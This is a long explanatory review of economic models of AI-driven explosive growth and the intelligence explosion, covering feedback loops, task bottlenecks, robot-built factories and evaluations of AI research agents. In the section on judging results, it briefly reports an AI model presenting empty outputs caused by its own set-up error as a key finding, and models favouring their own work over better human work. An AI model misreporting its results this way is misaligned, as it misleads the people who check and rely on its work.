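In an economy-wide loop, a sector that could never sustain its own acceleration may help to sustain another's. Davidson and colleagues built a growth model to capture this. Each kind of technology in the model has its own idea production function and diminishing returns, and progress in one sector can raise the productivity of research in the others. The sectors are connected by technological links, as when better chips make it possible to run more AI researchers, and by economic links, as when greater output pays for more chips and research.

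An invented economy with two technologies, software and chips, shows how these links combine. Each entry in the table is the percentage by which the flow of new technology in its row rises when the technology in its column gets 1 percent better.

| | Software 1% better | Chips 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of new software | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Flow of new chip technology | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With chips held fixed, 1 percent better software raises the flow of new software by only 0.5 percent. The flow grows more slowly than the stock, so software's growth rate declines. The same happens to chips when software is held fixed, because 1 percent better chips raise the flow of new chip technology by only 0.6 percent. But if both improve together, chips by 1.36 percent for every 1 percent in software, the flow of new software rises by 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.36, or about 1.04 percent. The flow of new chip technology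 rises by 0.6 + 0.6 × 1.36, or about 1.42 percent, which is 1.04 times the 1.36 percent improvement in chips. Both flows now grow slightly faster than the stocks they add to, so progress accelerates in both sectors.

If the table is read as a matrix, 1.04 is its dominant eigenvalue, the factor by which the matrix scales up the one mix of inputs whose proportions it leaves unchanged. According to Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration sustains itself when this eigenvalue exceeds one, however many sectors there are.

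With two sectors, growth explodes if the product of the links between them exceeds the product of their shortfalls, where a sector's shortfall is how far its effect on itself is below one. The shortfalls are 0.5 for software and 0.4 for chips, with a product of 0.20. The links are 0.4 and 0.6, with a product of 0.24, so growth explodes. Diminishing returns increase the shortfalls, so the faster ideas get harder to find in a sector, the stronger the links have to be for growth to explode. If the effect of chips on software were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the product of the links would be 0.18, the eigenvalue would be about 0.98 and progress would slow down.

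As in the toy equation, a value barely above the threshold makes the explosion very slow. If software takes a year to double the first time in this example, the infinite series of doublings takes more than 34 years.

The published calibration suggests that the real economy might cross the threshold with surprisingly little automation. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of the model for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the threshold at 13 percent of tasks if AI automates the same share in every sector. The calculation requires data only on labour's share of income, the returns to research in each technology and the share of tasks that AI performs.

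A simplified calculation with round numbers shows how the figure can be so low. Suppose AI performs a share f of the tasks in every sector, and the effective AI workforce (the number of chips, times their quality, times the efficiency of the software) grows by 1 percent. Every sector then has f percent more labour. In the long run this extra labour adds to the AI workforce in four ways:

| Where the extra labour goes | What it adds to the AI workforce |
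|---|---|
| Chip research, with r = 5 | 5f percent, through better chips |
| Software research, with r = 1 | f percent, through better software |
| Other research, with r = 1/3 | f/2 percent, through higher output that buys more chips |
| Production of goods | f percent, also through higher output that buys more chips |

(The third entry is f/2 and not f/3 because higher productivity also increases investment in ordinary capital.) The total is 7.5f percent. The loop returns more than the original 1 percent when f exceeds 1/7.5, or about 13 percent.

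Two thirds of this total comes from chip research, so automating a task there counts for five times as much as automating one in production. The r of 5 comes from Moore's law, since the efficiency of semiconductors doubled about every 18 months while the research workforce grew only a fifth as fast. If some of that progress came from discoveries in other industries, the true r would be lower and the threshold higher. With an r of 2 for chips, the same calculation gives a threshold of 22 percent.

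Growth would also rise well before the threshold. In the published calibration, automating 8 percent of tasks would double the economy's steady growth rate. Each round of feedback returns a fraction x of the round before, so the rounds add up to 1/(1 − x) times the first. That multiple is 2 when x is one half and 10 when x is nine tenths.

In another simulation, Davidson and colleagues automate all of software research and only 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. In the simplified calculation above, fully automating software research alone gives a total of exactly one, the borderline between slowing down and speeding up. Automating 5 percent of the other sectors as well raises it to about 1.3. If r for software is close to one, as several estimates in the previous section suggest, modest automation outside software could decide whether growth speeds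 up or slows down.

All these figures rest on a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is exactly one. Output can then keep growing however scarce the remaining human work becomes. If σ is lower, the tasks left to people increasingly limit output, and Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that these weak links restrain explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, but show that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

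According to Trammell and Korinek's review, when machines are plentiful and human tasks are essential, automating a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year produces steady exponential growth. For growth to accelerate, that fraction has to rise over time. If automation permanently runs ahead of the supply of machines, so that machines become the scarce input, the economy behaves as though machines could already do every task. A forecast based on this model therefore has to specify how automation changes over time as well as its level, and nobody can infer that path from today's labour share or past returns to research.

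### Chips, factories and the time they take

The model has many possible loops, and those that involve chips matter most to AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, describes three loops, in which AI improves software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. It gives very rough odds that each loop alone would make progress accelerate once AI does all the work in it, leaving aside regulation and conflict.

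| Loop | Main delay | Odds of acceleration | Room for improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 5 factors of ten, using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in this order, so it names three types of intelligence explosion. The first is the software explosion described in the previous section. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and Forethought gives the two loops together a 75 percent chance of accelerating. A full-stack explosion needs all three loops, including the one in which robots mine the materials and build the factories, and Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 90 percent.

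The odds are highest for physical production because copying a factory doesn't get harder the way finding ideas does. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as there are enough raw materials, and any improvement in their design pushes the return above one. This applies the argument about machines replacing labour, from the start of this section, to a single industry. The percentages are judgements. For chip technology, Forethought starts from an r of about 5, then adjusts for AI adding thinking but not laboratories.

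One objection is that the strongest loops are also the slowest. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less and chips about every two years, while robot technology may take one to four years. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained it, but manufacturing millions of humanoid robots would take years even after someone had developed a perfect one. Cunningham and colleagues leave the wider economic loops out of their calibration, partly because they expect those loops to be slower.

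Delays limit how soon and how suddenly growth could explode, but they don't weaken the loop. In Forethought's gradual scenario, the software and chip-design loops are too weak to accelerate, and progress continues at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 until robots and factories slowly speed it up. In a less even scenario, software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls until industry catches up. In the fastest scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI systems then find ways to shorten the delays in making chips.

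Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast the physical loop could run with existing production methods. It uses US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, along with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. From these, Binder computed the fastest rate at which the economy could reproduce itself if robots and AI did all the work. With realistic costs for the robots and computers, he gets a rate of 0.56 a year, or a doubling about every 15 months. Running all equipment around the clock raises the rate to 0.79, or a doubling in under 11 months. A later part of the series allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and for production methods from earlier decades, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

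These rates are maximums because they assume that the economy reinvests everything it produces. The United States invests about $5 trillion a year, or 17 percent of its $29 trillion economy. If growth falls in proportion, the rate of 0.56 becomes less than 10 percent a year, which is extraordinary by modern standards but below every numerical threshold for explosive growth given earlier. In an interview with Moorhouse (2026), Binder argued that competition would make it hard for anyone to hold growth down. That may well be true of rival states, but the industry tables can't support it because it is a claim about politics.

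The tables also show which sector most limits physical growth. With current technology it is energy, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, because power plants take longest to produce enough to replace themselves and everything used to build them. Faster growth in one sector can't make up for a shortage in another, so a company with unlimited AI engineers would still have to wait for electricity until someone designed a power source that could replace itself and its inputs sooner.

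One version of the economic loop is already running on a small scale. Cunningham and colleagues note that their economic model applies to a single AI company as well as to a country, since better AI models bring in revenue that buys chips and data for the next ones. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Human workers still build nearly all of it with money from the rest of the economy, which can't fund growth at this pace for long. The United States spent less than 2 percent of its output on information-processing equipment in 2024, and that share would pass half after five more doublings.

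If reinvestment were beginning to drive growth by itself, economic statistics should show rising investment in machines that make machines and a falling labour share of income well before output exploded. A software explosion could give much less warning. Trammell and Korinek report that an analysis updated to 2025 found neither faster growth nor a rise in capital's share of income that other causes couldn't easily explain. The supply chains for robots and computer equipment also showed little sign of an explosion.

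## The case that tasks left to humans hold output down

Davidson and colleagues' low thresholds assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of one, but several economists put σ well below one. In their models, even if machines can do nine tenths of all work almost for free, people's slow progress on the last tenth still limits output.

### What σ measures

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is roughly the percentage by which firms increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 percent. Firms use the two inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, when σ is zero, but buy whichever is cheaper when σ is very high.

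When a task gets cheaper relative to the others, the share of spending that goes to it rises if σ is above one and falls if σ is below one. Suppose its relative price halves. If σ is 2, firms use four times as much of it relative to the other tasks, so their relative spending on it doubles. If σ is one half, they use only 1.4 times as much, so their relative spending on it falls by about 30 percent. If σ stays below one and the price keeps falling, the task eventually makes up so little of total costs that further price cuts save almost nothing, and nearly all spending goes to the tasks that did not get cheaper.

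The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s. The usual example is a string quartet, which takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time, so live music has become expensive compared with factory goods. Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, takes the Baumol effect to mean that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

### Automating 90 percent of tasks

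Aghion, Jones and Jones put the Baumol effect into a growth model in which output combines a large number of tasks. If every task matters equally and Y_i is the quantity of task i, output is

Y = (average of Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is one half, both exponents are −1, and the formula is the same as the one for average speed over a journey. If a driver covered nine tenths of the road instantly and the last tenth at the old speed, the trip would still take a tenth of the old time.

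Suppose people do every task at first, and output is one. AI then takes over 90 percent of the tasks and does ten times as much of each as people did, while the workers on the other 10 percent carry on as before. Output becomes

Y = 1/(0.9/10 + 0.1) = 5.3

If AI does 100 times as much of each task it performs, output rises 9.2-fold, and even unlimited AI never raises it more than tenfold. The tasks people still do make up 10 percent of costs at the start, 53 percent when AI is ten times as productive and 92 percent when it is 100 times as productive.

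This calculation leaves out the people whose tasks AI took over. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has ten times as many workers, and output is much higher.

| AI's output on each automated task | Total output if workers stay where they are | Total output if workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the human level | 5.3 | 10 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 53 |
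| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 92 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100 |

In general, if α is the share of tasks that AI does, the ceiling on output is (1−α)^(−σ/(1−σ)) when workers stay in their old tasks and (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)) when they move to the tasks left to humans. The second ceiling is optimistic, since it requires a displaced accountant to be equally good at nursing or wiring houses.

Both ceilings depend heavily on σ. For the same 90 percent automation, they are 2.7 and 27 if σ is 0.3, and 1,000 and 10,000 if σ is 0.75. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, and an AI that became infinitely productive at just 1 percent of tasks would make output infinite.

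A ceiling also limits only the level of output, not how fast the economy reaches it. An economy growing at 2 percent a year takes more than 230 years to grow a hundredfold, while one growing at 30 percent takes about 18. Bottlenecks of this kind therefore rule out infinite output but allow nearly two decades of explosive growth, provided AI arrives and people can change jobs quickly enough.

### How fast the human share has to shrink

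Output can still become infinite if AI takes over every essential task, or if the share left to people shrinks towards zero fast enough to keep raising the ceiling on output. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, worked out how fast that share must shrink in AI research.

The simpler models of AI research add up the efforts of all researchers, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, if this were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks, with σ between them below one. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and only people can do the rest.

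Suppose each doubling of AI technology A multiplies the human-only share by 2^(−μ), so a larger μ means faster automation. With plenty of AI labour, research effort approaches the ceiling for workers who can move, and that ceiling rises in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of A = constant · A^(λμ/(1−σ) − β)

Progress can keep accelerating only if λμ is greater than (1−σ)β. With λ at 0.5, β at 1 and σ at 0.5, μ must exceed 1, so the human-only share must fall by more than half each time the technology doubles. With σ at 0.3, it must fall by more than 62 percent. Under these conditions, technology can become infinite in finite time even though people always keep some tasks.

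A shrinking human share isn't sufficient, because as AI takes over more tasks, a fixed stock of chips has to cover them all, leaving less AI labour for each. Software must also become efficient enough for the same chips to run more AI researchers, and the condition for that is similar to the requirement that r exceed one. Tadepalli's model leaves out the separate problem that experiments need computing power.

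The evidence on the human share looks fairly favorable to an explosion. Tadepalli defines a return to capability, λμ/((1−σ)β), which must exceed one for an explosion, and estimates it at 3.45. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22, so the return could also be below one. Much of the estimate comes from the growth of METR's time horizon and an assumption about how long research tasks take a skilled person. If the tasks that hold up research are hard for reasons other than length, the human share could shrink much more slowly than the horizon grows. The horizon is also measured at a 50 percent success rate, which is far too low for people to stop working on a task.

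### Growth forecasts from past automation

In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, one of the economists who built the task model, calls it distinctly possible that AI will lift growth above the 2 percent a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years. But he expects "weak links", his term for the tasks that hold back the rest, to slow the acceleration. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but their productivity has not risen in proportion. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. In the working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

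Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti quantified this, beginning with two thought experiments in which workers do not move to other work. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. If AI became infinitely productive at everything software does, GDP would rise by 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3, the value they prefer. Cognitive work that someone could do remotely might account for a third of GDP. Infinite productivity there would raise GDP by a little under a fifth at σ = 0.3, by half at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its present level at 0.75.

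These results are smaller than the ceilings for 90 percent automation mostly because the automated share is smaller. Jones and Tonetti also consider a long run where people keep 5 percent of tasks forever, such as calming a confused patient at night or running a kindergarten classroom. They calculate that if productivity at all other tasks became infinite, output would rise by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or 3.6 at their σ. If every worker moved into the remaining 5 percent of tasks, the ceiling would be 72-fold.

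To make a forecast, they needed to know how fast automation had progressed in the past, which no statistical office measures. In what they call their "heroic measurement", they asked ChatGPT to list 150 essential tasks for each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one in every year from 1920 to 2020. For American private business, the results imply that the share of tasks done by people fell from 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023, or about 1.7 percent a year. In the ceiling formula, with σ at 0.3, that decline raises output by 1.7/(1−0.3), or 2.4 percent a year, which is not far from the growth rate of American incomes.

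In their accounts, nearly all the benefit of automation comes from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, even with the same progress in machines. With σ at 0.1, the figure is 57 percent. These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's output. In private business, machines' productivity at a task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, but if the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's figure, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

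The growth model adds a feedback loop in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti run it with two sets of numbers. One assumes that change continues at its historical pace in private business. The other assumes that machines everywhere start improving as fast as they have in the computer industry.

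| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy becomes like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2 percent a year | 4.2 percent a year |
| Growth later | 2.5 percent a year in 2075 | Over 6 percent in 2030, nearly 10 percent in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13 percent above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |
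| Strength of the feedback (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

Φ corresponds to 1+ε in the toy equation, so growth explodes if Φ is above one. For the computer-industry case, the toy equation would put the singularity 23 years after the start. The full simulation takes about 40 years to reach it, because the weak links have to be automated first.

The slow case is almost exactly at the threshold. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, Φ passes one if automation runs at 1.75 percent a year, and they measure a rate of about 1.7 percent, which is too close to tell apart from 1.75. But the difference would show only slowly, and even just below the threshold, growth still rises, eventually to 19 percent a year.

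Whether a few tasks will always need a human matters little for forecasts of the next 75 years. Jones and Tonetti ran their slow case under three assumptions: that every task is eventually automated, that the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and that people keep 3 percent of tasks forever. Growth eventually explodes under the first assumption and settles at half a percent a year under the third, but the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth over that period depends instead on the speed of automation, which differs between the two columns of the table.

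The dates and percentages have also changed a good deal between versions, though the direction of the argument has stayed the same. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti put output 4 percent above trend in 2040 and 19 percent above it in 2060, and warned that their reliance on ChatGPT was the weak link in their results. The March version, which is the source of the table, lowers the 2060 figure to 13 percent. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post on a talk by Jones, a later draft lowers σ to 0.2, yet growth in its fastest case reaches 13 percent in 2040.

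### Could innovation go where the bottlenecks are?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, praises the historical part of this work but doubts that the forecast will change any optimist's mind, because a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. He was replying to the January draft, which predates the version with the fast computer-industry case in the table.

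His most important objection is that Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't let anyone direct new ideas to the tasks that limit output. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but real companies have a strong incentive to concentrate on the limiting tasks. In the earlier example, σ is one half, AI does 90 percent of tasks at 100 times the human level, and workers' productivity doesn't change. Doubling AI's productivity again would raise output by 4 percent, while doubling productivity on the remaining human tasks would raise it by 85 percent, and whoever managed that could charge accordingly.

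Firms have always had this incentive to save on costly labour, so the 1.7 percent a year already includes its effects. Teaching and nursing have been expensive for decades without becoming easy to automate. Coey's point changes the forecast only if AI makes a chosen problem easier to solve, as well as more profitable. He thinks it may, because AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work and search more efficiently among hypotheses. In the idea production function, that would mean a higher λ and a lower β than past data show.

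Coey also points out that the model has no loop in which AI improves AI. An idea for a better training method counts the same as an idea for a better tractor. The model therefore can't be used to test the software explosion that Eth and Davidson describe. Davidson and colleagues separate software from the rest of the economy, but they set σ to one in their calibration. The two groups could disagree about the forecast even if they agreed on every measurement.

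Two of his other suggestions concern the tasks left to humans. One is to add digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI. Machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can already replace people task by task, so the change would be to have a single technology take over many tasks at once. The other is to let people and machines work together on the same task. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their tasks by half a percent a year, a figure they chose by introspection, and long-run growth equals that rate if some tasks always need people. If AI helped a nurse or an electrician improve by 2 percent a year, long-run growth would be 2 percent.

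Bayesian Investor also disputes the bottleneck, arguing that σ limits growth in these forecasts because the scarce input is human labour, which nobody can manufacture. The post expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person around 2030. The remaining bottlenecks would then be inputs such as energy, which machines can supply by building more power plants. Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

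The logic is sound, and it implies that the time needed to build power plants would then limit growth, as in Binder's industry tables. The date is much less certain. According to the post itself, Jones's slow calibration puts human-level general labour in the 2040s or later, and this difference in timing explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth. The case for 2030 extends the trend in METR's time horizon from software to physical work, on the grounds that robots now mainly need more data, computing power and ordinary engineering. Whether consumers would still pay for human services once machines could do the work is a separate question.

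### The tasks still left in AI research

AI research includes choosing problems, running experiments, debugging code and judging results. If AI did only some of these tasks, the rest would limit research just as unautomated tasks limit output. Good treated designing machines as one activity, and many later scenarios treat AI research the same way.

Epoch AI tested whether models could take over its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Its graders marked the models' output by the standards they apply to employees, with 100 percent meaning that Epoch AI could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average of 65 percent for the two leading models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that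 none of the six models tested in November met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time, but Fable scored 17 points higher on Epoch AI's work.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI, itself a model developer, also estimates how often coding agents finish a research task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

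| Research task | Agents' success without human help |
|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 46 percent in October, 23 percent in March |
| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 35 percent in October, 13 percent in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79 percent, August to October |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25 percent, August to October |

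Agents have gone furthest in taking over the running of experiments, if monitoring is a fair guide. Monitoring a training run for signs of trouble is tedious and fairly well defined, but setting up an experiment is harder. In Epoch AI's October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study and gave the models under test too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing.

Coding and debugging are hard to classify as either work that models can do or work left to humans. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, including coding, than at open-ended work. Yet agents at OpenAI failed three times out of four on the code that serves its models. Writing code is evidently too broad to count as one task, and a laboratory may automate most of its programming and still have to wait for engineers to finish one difficult component.

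Judging results looks like a bottleneck. GPT-6 Astra presented the empty answers from its pilot study as a key finding about the models, when its own set-up mistake had caused them. In the November round, models had trouble picking out the important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. This weakness affects every other task, because somebody has to check what the agents produce. If checking took a fifth as long as doing the work, even unlimited agents could make a team of human checkers at most five times as productive.

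People also still choose most of the problems. In Epoch AI's trials, models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments, and in November they tended to reuse existing ideas. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up a system.

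AI may yet take over these tasks. In February Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. By October Epoch AI had dropped basic chart-making from its trial because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and staff had begun to automate that step in their daily work. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, but the company warned, according to EconoTimes, that researchers may have changed what they give to agents.

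For a rough estimate of what such rates would mean for research, suppose that agents can do 46 percent of research tasks, that σ is one half and that researchers move freely to the remaining 54 percent. Unlimited agents would then raise research output at most 3.4-fold, compared with 1.7-fold at March's success rate of 23 percent. A success rate is only a crude stand-in for the share of tasks that AI can do. An agent that fails may still save its user some time, which would raise the ceiling, but researchers probably don't give agents work they expect them to get wrong, which would lower it.

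## The case that AI speeds up its own research without running away

Several researchers accept that AI speeds up its own development but expect the effect to fade or stay finite. Most of their reasons would apply even if AI did every task in AI research and people no longer slowed it down.

### Growth spurts and low ceilings

AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than with others. Cunningham and colleagues work out the consequences for two algorithms that both have to run, so that their computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two algorithms, overall efficiency A follows from

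1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose AI improves only the second algorithm, which at first accounts for 80 percent of the computation. Doubling its efficiency cuts the total computation by 40 percent. Even infinite efficiency would cut it by only 80 percent, because the first algorithm would still need as much computation as before. Overall efficiency can therefore rise fivefold at most.

The acceleration stops long before that. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in the second algorithm directly raises the flow of further improvements to it by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent rise in overall efficiency makes AI capable enough to raise that flow by 1.5 percent. The second algorithm starts at 80 percent of the cost, so the two effects initially add up to 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.7. Cunningham and colleagues then subtract the rate at which the second algorithm's share of the cost is shrinking, which here equals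 the first algorithm's share, 0.2. The result is 1.5, and progress accelerates because this is above one. By the time the total cost has halved, the second algorithm makes up only 60 percent of it. The result is then 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.4, or one, and progress slows from that point on.

A growth spurt can also end because an algorithm has little room left to improve. For example, a kernel, a small program that carries out operations on a chip, can at most double its efficiency if it already runs at 50 percent. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, as in running finished models more efficiently or getting better answers out of them. They expect it to help less with designing new architectures, where a test can require an expensive training run.

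However, AI may start to improve the lagging algorithm too. One growth spurt could then lead into the next, and Davidson and colleagues' result that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks would apply. Tadepalli simulated gradual automation with randomly drawn values for the uncertain quantities, and progress exploded in 49 percent of the runs. Even a single spurt could raise overall efficiency a thousandfold before the part that AI can't improve stopped it, if the part it can improve made up 99.9 percent of the cost.

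### The apple-picking model

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR have a different explanation for why gains from AI might fade. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm. If the robot can reach a share h of them, then

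apples remaining = h · e^(−p_H·x_H − p_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−p_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on human and AI effort, and p_H and p_A are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can reach, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach.

Suppose agents can reach 40 percent of the apples and pick ten times as fast as people for the same money.

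| Budget | Share found by agents alone | Share found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |
| 20 | 40% | 86% |

The best strategy is to start with agents and switch to people after spending 1.8 units, when the agents have found a third of all the apples. From then on, people find the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar as they did before agents existed. AI has given research a one-time gain without changing its later speed. In most other models of AI research, AI multiplies researchers' productivity or adds to their number, so progress stays faster.

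The model also explains why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents in March 2026 could improve a leading algorithm by as much as a professional would in a week to a month. A second run would find little because the first had already found the easy improvements. Better AI models would find harder ones and bring another jump. Cunningham and Shetty think overall progress would probably still look smooth, since companies release AI models so often, so the jumps may be hard to see in the data.

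Some of the evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21 percent, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Two improvements from AI systems saved about 1 percent each, using standard tricks such as replacing slow Python loops with faster library code. In a similar project, Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes over two days. Around 20 worked, and together they made training about 11 percent faster.

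In July, METR (2026) used the speedrun to measure what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become better value than agents. METR interviewed two prolific contestants and estimated that each further 1 percent of speed costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. It then ran six agents, spending more than $10,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR repeated the measurements, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, enough to pay people for a speed-up of just over 1 percent.

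These results fit the apple-picking model well, but they come from one small problem and from agents working alone. People working with AI may gain much more, and staff at Anthropic have reported roughly fourfold productivity gains. The horizon also rose from nothing to thousands of dollars between the older and newer models, and both companies have since released stronger models. METR expects agents to eventually beat people at any budget. The horizon would then no longer exist, and AI research would be automated by many definitions.

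Cunningham and Shetty do allow for a runaway. In a second version of their model, the apples a robot picks make the next robot taller, so it can reach more apples. Let f be the number of apples per centimetre of height, and b the number of centimetres gained per apple. Each extra centimetre leads to b·f centimetres in the next generation, so growth sustains itself while b·f is above one. If b is 2, b·f is 1.6 where f is 0.8, and 0.8 where f is 0.4. The robot would grow rapidly at lower heights, where apples are dense, and slow down higher up, where they are sparser.

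We therefore don't know how many improvements are only slightly too hard for today's agents to find. METR takes the 700-fold gain in efficiency since GPT-2 as a sign that many more improvements remain. That gives some support to the forecast of a runaway, but it doesn't show how hard the remaining improvements are. The model also overstates what agents can contribute because, as Tadepalli points out, it treats AI labour as abundant, whereas a company with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many agents.

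### Lossy self-improvement and the complexity brake

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a less formal argument from his experience of training language models. In *Lossy self-improvement*, which he wrote for Interconnects in early 2026, he says a runaway needs models that keep improving their successors, gains that get bigger each time, and a loop that doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to undermine all three. He thinks that models will become central to AI development but that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

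One source of friction is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a model that scores better isn't always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together without spoiling anything else. Lambert says that in the later stages of training, more than 90 percent of the difficulty is in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. He also recalls that AutoML, a field that promised to automate model design when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, never changed how he worked. A smaller source of friction is that people will keep arguing over which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

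Lambert connects this with the "complexity brake", a term from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that further progress becomes harder as scientists understand more about intelligence. The passage Lambert quotes supports this with patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence because technology kept advancing long after the peak.

The equations also already include the brake as the exponent β, and Eth and Davidson still get an explosion if λ is larger than β. To rule out a runaway, Allen would have to show that the difficulty of research grows faster than the research workforce, or will start to.

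Something similar is true of lossiness. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the loop like an epidemic, with a reproduction number R that determines whether a small improvement leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next cycle:

R = χ · a / σ

In this formula, a is the gain in research productivity that better AI would bring without friction, χ is the fraction of that gain left after reviews, failed experiments and other friction, and σ is how fast research gets harder. If a is 1.5 and σ is 1, a loop that loses 20 percent of the gain has an R of 1.2, and each improvement is still larger than the last. If the loop loses 40 percent, R is 0.9 and the improvements shrink. Friction can therefore stop a runaway, but Lambert would need to show that the losses are large enough, and he doesn't estimate them.

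Burtsev expects the acceleration to end for a different reason. In his model, research gets harder as capability approaches the limit of the current approach to AI. In one illustrative case, R starts at 2 and falls to 1 halfway to that limit, after which successive improvements no longer get larger. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit. He also shows that companies can reach an R of 1 together even if none of them reaches it alone. If two companies each have an internal R of 0.7 and gain another 0.4 from the other's advances, each would slow down by itself, but the pair has an R of 1.1.

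The evidence on research judgment is mixed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from August 2026, describes a test based on two unpublished AI papers. Agents from leading companies had six days and thousands of dollars to answer each paper's main research questions. The papers' original authors rejected both resulting manuscripts. The agents proposed directions that impressed the experts but quickly dropped them because of results from poor or synthetic data.

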